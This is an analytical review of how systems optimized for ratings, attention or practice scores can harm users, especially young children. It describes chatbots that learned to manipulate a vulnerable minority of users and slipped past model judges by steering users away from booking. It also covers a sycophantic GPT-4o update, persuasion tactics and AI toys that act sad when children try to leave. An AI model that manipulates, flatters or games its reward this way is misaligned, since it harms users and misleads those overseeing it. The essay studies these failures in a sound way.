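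If the manipulation does 10 points of real damage to each vulnerable user, then in a service with 100,000 users, 2,000 people suffer badly while measured satisfaction rises by 0.02.

Standard tests can also miss the harm. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth. The scores often barely changed, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored the same as the untrained one. The test questions contained none of the cues that set off its harmful behavior.

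### Safety training and model judges

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix general safety examples into every round of training. In therapy conversations, this made little difference to the harmful behavior, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and veto harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions, including one that gave the judge a written set of principles and one that used vetoed replies as examples of what not to do. The judges often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and instead steered users away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New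 York. In therapy conversations, the judges caught most openly harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned harmful habits from borderline conversations that passed.

Reading the trained chatbot's reasoning helped only a little. The researchers let it write private notes before it replied, and in those notes it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The experiment's main limit is that it had no real users. A language model produced the ratings, and its prompts determined which users would reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues call the advice task unrealistic because users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience. They reply that a small minority of such users is enough, which seems right, but simulations can't show how large that minority is in any real product or how easy its members are to recognize. Other evidence, from real users, addresses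 some of these questions.

### Evidence from real users

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Before the launch, automated tests generally looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

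OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on Monday. Several changes went out at once, so we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed. An update that flatters a great many people is much easier to notice than one that treats 2% of them badly, so the quick correction is less reassuring than it looks.

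In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether users of social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. They found these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. For example, users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, so the predictions favored wordy answers. Users also often gave one at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. But the researchers wanted to raise engagement, and their live tests measured whether people used the chatbots more, not whether they were better off.

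*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing approval with harm in real users. An automated classifier searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, with fewer than one conversation in a thousand carrying a severe risk of distorted beliefs. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

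Some of the rated conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. Among these, approval was again above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their own values or judgment, often with signs of regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect only the harm that people notice. These data come only from people who chose to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model of the kind used to train Claude, and found that selecting replies by its scores did not change the rate of such behavior much.

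Approval can rise when a system deliberately manipulates its users. In *Power of Words* (2025), people talked to chatbots, some of which used persuasive tactics to draw out private information. They gave higher trust and satisfaction ratings to the chatbot that switched tactics during the conversation than to one that used none. The researchers designed the tactics, so the experiment doesn't show that a system trained on ratings would learn to use them.

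### Children and users with impairments

None of these researchers studied young children or people with cognitive impairments as a separate group, but the arithmetic applies to them too. With the same invented gains and losses, manipulating everyone produces a net gain once more than a third of users are vulnerable. A general chatbot is probably well below that share, but an app for four-year-olds might exceed it, and then the system wouldn't need to identify the vulnerable users. In a product for all ages, a model might use simple vocabulary or repeated questions as cues to target children or people with dementia, but that is only an inference from the simulations.

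Lang and colleagues' theorem also applies to any rater who sees only part of what happens, including a parent who reads a weekly summary. But it assumes that raters reliably favor what they believe is better, which may not be true of a four-year-old, who might tap the smiling face because it wobbles.

Wen and colleagues did not study raters less capable than skilled adults, so their results don't show whether children would be even easier to mislead. The answer may depend on how a child rates. Taps that have nothing to do with the app's behavior are useless as a reward, but they don't push the system in a bad direction. Taps that follow every burst of confetti do push it in a bad direction, because the system can get more of them by showing more confetti.

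A system that learns from approval may also harm users by failing to give them help they need. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of robots that adapt to their users, argues that a therapy or rehabilitation robot built for acceptance may stick to comfortable exercises and avoid harder but necessary ones. The argument is plausible, but no experiment in the review tests it. Similarly, a picture-word app could show only words the child already knows and receive a smiling face for each.

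Liang and colleagues' remedy is to ask for the rating after the outcome. This is hard to do with young children, because a child would have to connect whether she knows a word in March with an app she used in February. Someone else could judge the outcome for her, but then the system would no longer be learning from her approval.

Approval is a better guide for the music tablet, because enjoyment in the moment is part of what the tablet is for, and the woman may report it accurately. But her approval doesn't reflect how the music affects the rest of her day. If a favourite dance tune every evening keeps her awake until three, the tablet will still play it again the next day because she sincerely "liked" it at eight o'clock.

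## Does holding a young child's attention help the child?

Young children give unreliable ratings, but a camera can measure their attention and a server log can count the minutes they watch. That makes attention an easy objective for a children's product to adopt. It also seems reasonable, because a child who is looking elsewhere can't learn what is on the screen, but this doesn't show that more attention means more learning.

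### An experiment with toy monsters

Shepherd and Kidd (2024), in *Visual engagement is not synonymous with learning in young children*, tested that step directly. Children aged three to six sat at a monitor with an eye-tracker, usually on a parent's lap. The parents wore blindfolds, or closed their eyes and listened to music, so they couldn't steer the child. A recorded voice taught invented names for six small toy monsters, with phrases such as "What a nice X!", and each toy appeared twice. Some children, chosen at random, saw the toys on a plain grey background. The others saw them in front of silent, colourful videos of natural-looking scenes, a different one each time.

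The children then took two tests. In the first, two toys appeared on the screen and the voice asked the child to find one of them. The answer counted as correct if the child looked longer at the right toy, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. In the second, an experimenter put all six real toys on a table and asked the child to hand them over by name, one at a time. The experimenter returned and shuffled the toys after each request, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

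Fifty-five children completed the study, and 49 of them produced usable eye-tracking data. Shepherd's doctoral thesis, *Learning with Limited Attention* (2026), reports the same experiment and adds ratings, from 1 (hardly at all) to 5, of how much 43 of the children fidgeted while the voice was teaching them.

| | Plain background | Moving background |
|---|---|---|
| Children with usable eye-tracking data | 26 | 23 |
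| Time spent looking at the screen | 81.0% | 87.4% |
| Looked longer at the right toy | 72.4% | 71.6% |
| Handed over the right toy | 53% | 47% |
| Average fidgeting | 3.70 | 2.85 |

The moving backgrounds held the children's gaze for longer, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001), but they didn't detectably improve word learning. Scores on the screen test were almost identical, and the six-point gap on the table test, about a third of a toy per child, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). The children also fidgeted less with the moving backgrounds, but fidgeting didn't predict learning in either group. The story-reading bear described at the start earns points for gaze and loses them for fidgeting, so the moving backgrounds would have raised its score on both counts.

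In a second result, which has attracted more notice, children who saw plain backgrounds tended to hand over more of the right toys the more they looked at the screen. Among children who saw moving backgrounds, those who looked more tended to hand over fewer. The difference between the two patterns was statistically significant after adjusting for age (p = 0.0017), but appeared only on the table test.

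The experiment can't establish that too much looking made those children learn less, because Shepherd and Kidd randomly assigned only which children saw moving backgrounds, not how long they looked at them. A child who can't pull her eyes away from a moving picture may also be slower to learn new words, perhaps because her self-control or vocabulary is less developed than that of other children her age. In their discussion, Shepherd and Kidd write that raising attention "resulted in worse learning outcomes", but the group with more attention didn't do significantly worse, so the group comparison doesn't support that claim.

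We also can't conclude that the backgrounds were harmless, because the sample is small. A rough calculation from the reported p-value suggests that the moving backgrounds could have lowered the average child's score on the table test by as much as 21 percentage points or raised it by as much as 9. The children were volunteers at a science museum and a university laboratory in or near Berkeley, California. They were tested right after the lesson, so we don't know what they remembered a week later.

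Shepherd and Kidd lean towards overstimulation as the reason the most attentive children learned least, meaning that the bright, moving picture overloads a child's still-developing control of attention. The children's stiller bodies fit that idea, but they also fit absorption, and the experiment had no separate measure of overload. The time children spent looking at the toy itself didn't predict what they learned in either group. This counts against the simplest explanation, that they were distracted by the scenery, which the eye-tracker also counts as looking at the screen.

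Even without the correlation, the group result is a problem for an adaptive system. If the picture-word app used a bandit algorithm to choose between these two backgrounds by looking time, it would soon give nearly every child the moving one. The developers would see attention rise from 81% to 87% but have no evidence that any child had learned an extra word. If the reversed correlation also holds up in larger samples, the app would be relying on looking time in the version where a high figure is a bad sign for learning.

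### What competition for attention selects

No bandit algorithm is needed for this kind of selection. Producers who earn money from advertising already have a reason to keep whatever holds children's eyes, and Shepherd looked for traces of it in the videos themselves. The measure was flicker, which is how much the brightness of the picture changes from one frame to the next:

flicker = average over all frames of Σ |L(now) − L(previous frame)|

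L is the brightness of a pixel, and the sum runs over every pixel in the frame. Cuts, flashes and fast movement all raise the sum. Flicker is also one of the best predictors of where people look in a moving scene.

Shepherd sampled popular preschool videos from advertising-funded YouTube Kids channels, paid streaming services such as Netflix and Disney+, and the American public broadcaster PBS. The comparison excluded opening songs, end credits and advertisement breaks. Adjusted for publication year, the paid videos had significantly less flicker than the advertising-funded ones, and the PBS videos had even less. Newer videos also flickered more than older ones.

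The differences could partly reflect the kinds of programme in each group, since a song with dancing animals will flicker more than a quiet story, whoever pays for it. A comparison within one series partly addresses this. *CoComelon*, a cartoon series built around nursery songs, appears on both YouTube and Netflix, and the sampled YouTube videos had 54% more flicker than the Netflix episodes. The producer was the same, but the episodes weren't matched for content.

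Shepherd argues that this puts children from poorer families at a disadvantage, citing a survey in which half of children aged eight or under in low-income families watched YouTube every day, compared with 29% in high-income families. But no child watched these videos as part of the study, so it measured what producers supply, not how flicker affects viewers. To show harm, the thesis relies on other research, including the toy-monster experiment, in which the two groups learned about equally well. The flicker results are better evidence about incentives, because videos had more flicker when their producers earned money from attention.

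### The effect of autoplay

Designers can also hold a child without touching the content at all. Alexis Hiniker and colleagues built a tablet app called "Coco's Videos" to study what happens when a video ends. The researchers gave it to 24 families with children aged three to five and followed them for three weeks, according to a summary by a vendor, MeeVee's *Can giving children more control reduce screen-time battles?* Before watching, the child put together a playlist and chose something to do afterwards, such as reading a book. The families tried three versions of what came next:

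- In the neutral version, the app reminded the child of the plan, and the child could stop or start a new playlist.
- In the lock-out version, the app gave the reminder and then refused to play anything more for a while (three minutes, in MeeVee's account).
- In the autoplay version, related videos started by themselves as soon as the playlist ended.

In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Research Suggests Well-Designed Preschool Apps Can Encourage Family Engagement and Self-Regulation*, Hiniker reports that when the playlist simply ended, children regularly put the tablet away themselves, even though they knew they could watch more. They often announced that they were done and what they would do next. With autoplay, they watched for longer, were less likely to switch the tablet off themselves, talked less about their next activity and more often needed a parent to step in. The lock-out worked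 no better than the reminder, according to MeeVee, so most of the benefit seems to have come from giving children an ending at all. Parents disliked autoplay. "As soon as the next one starts, it's so much harder to stop," said Julie Kientz, one of the researchers, in the University of Washington's account (2018).

Twenty-four families is a small sample, and these summaries don't give effect sizes. But each family tried all three versions, so differences between families can't explain the pattern. Unlike surveys of manipulative apps, the experiment also let children choose from the same videos in every version, so their extra minutes with autoplay don't mean that they liked the videos more or got more from them. A system that optimized minutes of use would adopt autoplay and count the extra minutes as an improvement, even though autoplay had taken away the child's own decision to stop.

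The result also complicates the claim that young children can't protect themselves by leaving. Many of these three- to five-year-olds did leave when the design allowed them a moment to do so, but autoplay removed that moment.

The time young children spend attending to an app often comes out of conversation. In another study, which Hiniker describes in the same article, children aged four to six played in a laboratory with a parent, once with ordinary toys and once with their favourite tablet games. With the tablet, they talked to the parent less, ignored more of the parent's remarks and sometimes trailed off mid-sentence. The kind of app made a big difference. Games that demanded constant responses interrupted the conversation, while drawing apps and open-ended games let children look up, explain what they were doing and invite the parent in. An app tuned to prevent every glance away from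 the screen would count those glances at a parent as failures. Talk with the family was also among the things the objective left out in the earlier calculation of a child's day.

### How producers test attention

Television producers measured children's attention long before app developers did. In the late 1960s the psychologist Edward Palmer, who led research for *Sesame Street*, showed children test material on a television while a projector beside it displayed a slide that changed every few seconds. Observers noted when each child looked away from the television at the slides. This showed, moment by moment, which scenes kept children's attention despite a mild distraction.

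Palmer's team also tested whether children understood and learned from what they had watched, and the producers used both kinds of evidence. In test episodes shown in 1969, children's attention dropped during the street scenes, which had only human actors. Much of the show's teaching about everyday life took place in those scenes, and the producers added puppets to them. They could identify failing scenes from children's attention, but they needed the other tests to find out whether a popular scene taught anything.

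Moonbug, the company that now owns *CoComelon*, has used a similar device called the Distractatron. MDLinx's *This top 10 kid's show actually hurts development*, which draws on a report in the New York Times, describes a small screen beside the main one that plays dull, everyday scenes, such as someone pouring coffee, for about 20 seconds each. Staff note whenever the child looks away from the show. On its own, this test shows only whether a scene holds the child's attention better than the dull footage does. It can't show whether the child kept watching because the story makes sense to a two-year-old or because something bright moves every second.

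Moonbug rejects the charge that its programmes are addictive or overstimulating. Its chief creative officer, Rich Hickey, said in *‘CoComelon’ turns to UCLA to prove its videos aren’t addictive* (2026) that the company makes "age-appropriate content", ranging from slow bedtime videos to faster ones meant to get children moving. In 2023 it recruited the Center for Scholars & Storytellers, a research group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to assess its shows and draw up guidelines. Moonbug (2026) published the result in June as four principles:

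1. Help children understand real-life moments.
2. Model positive relationships.
3. Encourage learning through play.
4. Tell inclusive stories with depth and care.

The center's judgment of the existing shows was mixed. Its founder, the psychologist Yalda Uhls, told Variety in *Cocomelon Aims to Debunk ‘Addicting’ Concerns With Learning Principles* that most of the content scored a one on a scale from zero to two. She also said that a research review had found no good evidence that such programmes are addictive or that rapid cuts harm children, and called the data "fairly inconclusive". Moonbug chose the center and still works with it, so her assessment isn't independent, but it is a reason to be cautious about the more extreme claims parents share online.

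The center's position is closer to the critics' on learning than on harm, though. Uhls said that preschoolers struggle to learn as much from videos with frequent cuts, even if the cuts don't damage their attention span. Under the new guidelines, writers should therefore avoid distractions and stray songs while a character is dealing with a real-life situation, even though these might do well on the Distractatron.

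It is uncertain how far the principles will change the programmes. The Center for Scholars & Storytellers' *Building Learning Principles for Preschool Video* says that learning consultants should join each show at the start and review it at least three times, but describes this as a goal that not every show meets yet. The four principles describe what a good story contains. A team could follow them all and still not know whether any child had learned something from the episode, because finding out requires a test with children.

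### When software does the tuning

In a television studio, somebody reads the notes and decides what to change. An adaptive system makes changes without that person, and if it is built to hold attention, it can settle on versions that slow learning. In the maths game *Battleship Numberline*, players try to hit a hidden ship by estimating where a number belongs on a number line. In 2013 Derek Lomas and colleagues reported two online experiments, with about 10,000 and 70,000 players, that varied the game's difficulty. They had expected moderate difficulty to be the most engaging, but people nearly always played longer when the game was easier, and the most engaging versions produced the slowest learning.

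In *Interface Design Optimization as a Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2016), Lomas and another group of colleagues then let bandit algorithms choose among designs of the game. The algorithms efficiently found designs that scored well on engagement, but the winners had targets so large that players could hardly miss, even without knowing where the number belonged. The paper concludes that people must stay involved to make sure the system is optimizing the right metric. The algorithms had worked properly, but they had no information about learning, so only a person who looked at the winning designs could notice that they required almost no maths.

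The players were mostly schoolchildren, not preschoolers, but a picture-word app tuned to maximize playing time could also end up showing children words they already know.

A talking toy can also respond when the child tries to leave. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of toys with built-in AI chatbots in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Some of the toys acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to leave. This resembles autoplay but is more personal, since a four-year-old who would happily close a video may not want to make a friend sad. The tests don't show that this makes children stay longer, or that the makers trained the toys to do it. A chatbot can learn sad goodbyes from the human writing it was trained on, though tuning it for longer conversations could make them more common.

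### When attention is informative

The best argument that holding a child's attention helps is that attention is necessary for learning, as Shepherd and Kidd themselves write. There is also evidence that attention is a sign of learning. In research they cite, including Kidd's own, children look longest at events that are neither fully predictable nor completely surprising, which are probably the ones they can learn most from. In Shepherd and Kidd's plain-background group, more looking went with more learning.

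Both sides can be right, because at least two things draw a child's eyes. Write the attention a product gets as

A = I + C

where I is interest in something the child can understand and learn from, and C is capture by brightness, movement and noise. The formula is only a sketch, since the two surely interact. If C is the same for everything being compared, differences in A come from I, and attention is a useful guide. That is roughly the situation with plain grey backgrounds. If the system is free to change C, it can raise A without raising I at all, and capture is usually the cheaper of the two. Adding a spinning star to every screen takes an afternoon, while finding the right next word for a particular child is the hard problem the app was meant to solve.

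In 1979 Elizabeth Lorch, Daniel Anderson and Stephen Levin showed *Sesame Street* to five-year-olds, some of whom had toys in the room. The children with toys looked at the screen about half as much as the others, yet understood just as much. But within each group, a child who was looking when a piece of information appeared was more likely to answer a question about it correctly. The researchers proposed that the children followed the programme well enough to look up when something worth seeing was coming. Attention was partly a result of understanding, so taking away the toys increased attention without improving understanding.

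What a child attends to also matters more than the total amount of attention. In an eye-tracking study by Neuman, Samudra and colleagues (2020), 83 preschoolers watched one educational story with an adult and another alone. They paid more attention to the words being taught when the adult was there. But this attention appeared to help them learn to say words only when the story repeated those words less often, possibly because frequent repetition gives an inattentive child several more chances to learn a word.

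Low attention is usually easier to interpret than high attention. If a child looked away every time the app showed a heron, she probably hasn't learned what a heron looks like, and the app could show it again or try a different story. If she watched all of it, she may have learned the word, or she may have been watching the spinning star. The app can use looking time to find activities that don't hold children's attention, as long as its designers don't let it adjust the brightness, pace or sound effects. To choose among the activities that children do watch, it has to check which words they know.

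## Which measures of learning can a tutoring program safely pursue?

Answers are better evidence of learning than looking time, and the picture-word app records one with every tap. But a correct tap can come from knowing the word, from luck or from a hint, and the app logs all three the same way. A program that optimizes for correct answers needs a way to distinguish them, and someone still has to check the result with a test outside the program.

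### Estimating what a child knows

Knowledge tracing is the usual way to allow for luck. It estimates, from a learner's answers, the probability that she has learned a skill. The best-known version is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1994. It assumes that a skill is either learned or not, and that nobody forgets a skill once they have learned it. For one word in the app, it needs four numbers:

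- p, the probability that the child already knows the word
- t, the learning rate, which is the chance that she learns it during one try
- g, the guess rate, which is the chance of a correct tap from a child who doesn't know the word
- s, the slip rate, which is the chance of a wrong tap from a child who does

After each tap, Bayes' rule turns p into a revised estimate p′:

after a correct tap: p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

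after a wrong tap: p′ = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

The child may also have learned something from the try itself, so the program finishes with

new p = p′ + (1 − p′)t

Tutoring programs often count a skill as mastered once this estimate passes 0.95, and then move on.

Suppose p starts at 0.3, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a slip rate of 0.1. The developers set the guess rate at 0.2, which suits a screen with five pictures. Later they add a screen with only two pictures for the youngest children and forget to raise the guess rate to 0.5.

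| Correct taps in a row | Estimate with g = 0.2 | Estimate with g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

With the wrong guess rate, the app stops teaching the word after three correct taps in a row instead of the six it would require with the right rate, which puts the estimate still just under 0.95 after five. A child who is guessing between two pictures has a one-in-eight chance of getting the first three right. If she starts with forty words she doesn't know, the app will count about five of them as mastered straight away and stop teaching them.

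Optimization makes this error worse. If a bandit algorithm chooses how many pictures to show to maximize the number of words that pass 0.95, it will settle on two pictures because words pass fastest that way. A separate guess rate for each screen would fix this problem, but the developers would have to do the same for every other feature that makes a correct tap easier, such as a silly wrong picture or a voice that stresses the right one.

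Guess rates also vary between products, so a developer can't simply copy a number from a published system. *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Tithi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used 0.3 for undergraduates practising logic.

The model can also underestimate what a learner knows. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, taught programming to teenagers, who rarely get a program right on the first try, often because of a typing error rather than a misunderstanding. Ordinary knowledge tracing would therefore have rated them as never mastering anything. In the picture-word app, a child whose palm keeps brushing the wrong picture could spend weeks on words she already knows.

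### Right answers without learning

Researchers who study tutoring software say learners are "gaming the system" when they get correct answers by exploiting the program's hints and feedback instead of working them out. Learners commonly do this by asking for hints until the last one gives the answer, or by trying every option in turn. Chung and colleagues show a milder example from their own chatbot. A student who had to write code that determines whether a number is odd asked how to solve the problem, then for a hint, then whether "if" was needed, and finally just for the answer. The chatbot had instructions not to give answers before the student had made a real effort, so it asked what the student had tried.

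A four-year-old can do this without meaning to cheat. If each wrong picture disappears when she taps it, she only has to keep tapping until the celebration starts.

In knowledge tracing, a hint that gives the answer away amounts to a very high guess rate. Suppose the right picture glows, and children tap it 90% of the time whether or not they know the word. Then g = 0.9 and 1 − s = 0.9, so a correct tap gives no evidence about whether the child knows the word, and the first equation leaves p unchanged. After three such taps the estimate should be only 0.49, and the rise from 0.3 comes entirely from the assumed learning rate. A program that still uses a guess rate of 0.2 will report 0.98.

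An early hint gets the child her celebration and raises the policy's score, so nothing in the loop discourages early hints. The simplest defence is to ignore taps that follow a hint when updating the estimate, and to ask about the word again later without a hint.

### Policies rewarded for correct answers

*PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) simulated the kind of teaching such a reward produces. A small reinforcement learning program chose at every step whether to teach, quiz or review. It lost 1 point for each step, gained 1 for a correct quiz answer, lost 0.2 for a wrong one, and gained 500 when the simulated learner had mastered every concept. A quiz step therefore netted zero points if the learner answered correctly, while teaching and reviewing always lost a point.

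The trained program needed about 25 or 26 steps to reach full mastery, depending on the version, while a fixed rotation of teaching, quizzing and reviewing needed 37. The trained program quizzed most, taught less and reviewed least. Quizzes made up 36.1% of its steps in one version and 38.6% in the other, compared with a third in the fixed rotation.

Hallmark calls this policy "quiz-dominant", which seems too strong for a shift of three to five percentage points. Real people also tend to remember things better after recalling them for a quiz, so a few extra quizzes might do no harm. The bigger problem is that the simulated learners never forgot anything. Reviewing therefore had no lasting benefit, and faster mastery meant only that the simulator reached a final state sooner. Hallmark makes the same point and doesn't present the result as evidence about real learners.

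An experiment with real children gave a less clear result. *Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin, 2025) reports on 56 pupils aged seven to ten at a German primary school, who used a reading app for 45 minutes once or twice a week for five weeks. When a child made a mistake, a cartoon owl could encourage her, offer a hint or show the solution. A reinforcement learning policy chose among these responses for 29 children, and the owl followed a fixed schedule written by experts for the other 27. The policy earned a reward when the child's next answer was correct, and the reward was larger if she had made few mistakes in that game.

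The policy's rewards rose, but its pupils' reading didn't improve more than the other group's. Before and after the five weeks, the children took a standard test of finding the word that doesn't belong in a sentence, such as "My friend is eight young years old." The average percentile rose from 38.2 to 52.8 with the adaptive owl and from 33.5 to 51.2 with the fixed one, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

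The experiment had so few children that it could easily have missed a small benefit or harm, and the policy was still changing when the five weeks ended. The policy's choice of when to show the solution deserves more study. It showed the solution more often to children who were struggling and gave more chances to try again to those who had been doing well. Showing the solution is an easy way to make the next answer correct, so the reward may have encouraged it. Riedmann and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and showing a solution to a struggling child can be good teaching.

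### Practice scores and test scores

The clearest evidence that practice scores can mislead comes from older students. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised without AI, some could use ChatGPT, and others had a version that gave hints but not answers.

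The main figures appear in KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. In this table, the group without AI is set at 100.

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| ChatGPT | 148 | 83 |
| Hint-giving version | 227 | about 100 |

If a bandit algorithm had chosen among these three by practice score, it would have given every student the hint-giving version, and they would have learned about as much as without it. Given only the first two, it would have picked the one that lowered test scores. The hints did remove the harm, which is an important result for designers. But practice scores more than doubled while test scores stayed the same, so the size of the practice gain is a very poor measure of learning.

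The students couldn't tell either. Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, including the high achievers.

### Words still known later

A test outside the program solves part of this problem, because students must answer without the program's hints and two-picture screens. The timing of the test matters too. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson described a way to teach German vocabulary so that students would still know the words on a delayed test.

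Atkinson's model classed each word as unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. A student answers a temporarily learned word correctly today but can later forget it. The objective was to maximize the number of words permanently learned by the end, because the model assumed that the student would have forgotten the temporary ones by the time of the test. Working out the best sequence for many words is hard, so Atkinson's program planned only one step ahead, choosing the word most likely to become permanently learned on the next try.

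Suppose the picture-word app is choosing between "cup", which the child got right a moment ago, and "heron". In this invented example, if the app shows "cup" again, she has a 95% chance of being right and a 5% chance of moving the word into lasting memory. For "heron", the chances are 50% and 25%. A program that maximizes correct taps would show "cup" again, while one that uses Atkinson's objective would show "heron", even though the child is more likely to get it wrong.

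This objective also rewards the program for returning to old words at intervals, which Hallmark's reward did not. But it depends on a good model of memory, because the program can't observe whether a word is permanently learned. Someone has to run the delayed test to check whether the model was right.

### A reward built from a test

Other researchers have put the test score itself into the reward. Bassen, Balaji and colleagues built an online course in basic linear algebra for Amazon employees (*Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, 2020). It had twelve short activities, including videos, written explanations, worked examples and questions. Learners took a six-question test, did the activities the program chose, and took the same test again.

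The program received small bonuses along the way to encourage it to try longer courses, but these cancel out by the end. What remains is

total reward = 1 + Σ max(0, after − before) − 0.2 × number of activities

The sum runs over the six questions, each scored 0 or 1 before and after the course. The last term is a penalty for the learner's time, so an activity is worth assigning only if it adds at least 0.2 correct answers on average, or one more correct answer for every five learners who do it.

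The flaw is the "max", which adds a point when an answer goes from wrong to right but subtracts nothing when an answer goes from right to wrong. Suppose the picture-word app used this reward. Before a lesson on herons, a girl can pick out a duck and a swan. Afterward, she calls every water bird a heron. She has gained one word and lost two, but the lesson still earns one point. An activity that teaches three words and leaves the child confused about three others would score higher than one that teaches two and causes no confusion.

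Guessing creates false gains too. If a child guesses between two pictures on both tests, she has a one-in-four chance of being wrong the first time and right the second. Over six questions, that adds 1.5 points on average, although she has learned nothing. If the measure were instead the second score minus the first, lucky gains and unlucky losses would cancel out on average.

Bassen and colleagues chose the formula so that the program would ignore learners who guessed right on the first test or made a careless mistake on the second, which helped it learn faster and more consistently. That may be a reasonable trade-off for adults who are learning something new and can complain if a lesson confuses them. For young children, a program ought to subtract the losses, even if it then learns more slowly.

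Bassen and colleagues assigned 1,830 of the 1,987 people who enrolled to the program's schedule, 91 to a fixed sequence of all twelve activities, and 66 to a version where they chose their own activities. Over time, the program went from giving each learner about ten activities on average to about four. Its learners improved more than those in the fixed sequence and about as much as those who chose their own activities, though the latter were more likely to drop out. The researchers measured improvement as the plain difference between the test scores, so the flaw in the reward didn't inflate these results.

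However, the second test came right after the course, so nobody knows what the learners remembered a month later. The program also trained on the same six questions that the researchers used to judge it. It could therefore do well by finding the activities that help most with those questions, even if they teach little else about the subject. To check for this, researchers need a held-out measure, an outcome they measure but never use to train or tune the system. For the picture-word app, that could be a second set of pictures for the same words.

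The reward also left out people who quit. Bassen and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for losing learners. A children's product would need one, because otherwise the program could improve its average by driving away the children who struggle most.

### How often has reinforcement learning helped?

We can't tell from a single trial whether this approach usually works. A 2019 review by Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill covered 41 experiments in which a policy learned from data chose what students did next. The experiments compared these policies with baselines, which are other ways of choosing, such as a fixed or random order. In 21 experiments, at least one learned policy significantly beat every baseline. Ten found no significant difference, and in one a baseline did better. In most of the rest, learned policies helped only weaker students or beat some baselines but not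 others.

Results differed greatly among five groups of experiments:

| What the policy chose or aimed at | Example | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Which separate item to practise | Foreign words | Beat the baselines in 11 of 14 experiments |
| Which examples of a concept to show | Numbers that follow a hidden rule | Most beat at least some baselines |
| The order of topics that depend on each other | Fractions | None clearly beat its baselines |
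| The type of activity for a fixed topic | A worked example or a problem to solve | 4 of 10 succeeded, and 4 more helped weaker students |
| Something other than learning | Less time per problem, more game levels completed | Both reached their objective but didn't show better learning |

The most successful group also had the best theory behind it. Psychologists have studied memory for word lists since the nineteenth century, and they know that people remember more when repetitions are spread out over time. Policies that used a model of forgetting could use this finding. Two of the vocabulary experiments that found no benefit used a simpler model without forgetting. In the one experiment where a baseline won, the learned policy used Atkinson's model, and the baseline used a more detailed theory of memory whose settings nobody had fitted to data.

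No comparable theory exists for the order of topics in a course. A policy that chooses the order has to learn from data alone how each topic affects the next, which may take an enormous number of students.

So theory probably helps, since a model of memory rules out many bad policies before any child encounters them and leaves the system fewer to search. But the groups also differ in that vocabulary experiments usually involve simple tasks and people who are new to the language, both of which make improvement easier to detect. Weak baselines also explain some of the success. Of the experiments that found a benefit, 71% compared the policy only with a random order or with other learned policies not known to work well, while 35% of the other experiments did so. Only three of the 15 classroom experiments found that a learned policy significantly beat its baselines for students in general.

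Many studies still do not include tests with real learners. Riedmann and colleagues cite a later review of 80 publications on reinforcement learning in education, 37 of which relied on simulations or existing records of student activity. The Uli experiment was meant to help fill this gap. It found no significant difference between the policy and a strong baseline, which fits the pattern in the earlier review.

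### Newer trials

Two trials from 2026 were more encouraging, though one shows how much depends on what goes into a test score. Tithi and colleagues gave 113 undergraduates a logic tutor that offered two kinds of worked example, either a partly finished proof or a proof with mistakes to find. The tutor chose between them at random for one group, by knowledge tracing for another, and by a reinforcement learning policy for a third. Average scores on the final test problems were 65.7 with random choice, 72.3 with knowledge tracing and 72.5 with reinforcement learning.

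These scores combined accuracy, speed and the number of steps in the proof. Accuracy alone was 72.1, 74.8 and 74.7, and those differences were not significant, so much of the advantage seems to come from faster or shorter proofs. The reinforcement learning policy had trained on a reward that multiplied test score by a bonus for speed, which helps explain why its students were quick. Speed is useful in a logic course, but in a picture-word app a speed bonus could reward a child for tapping before the word has finished playing.

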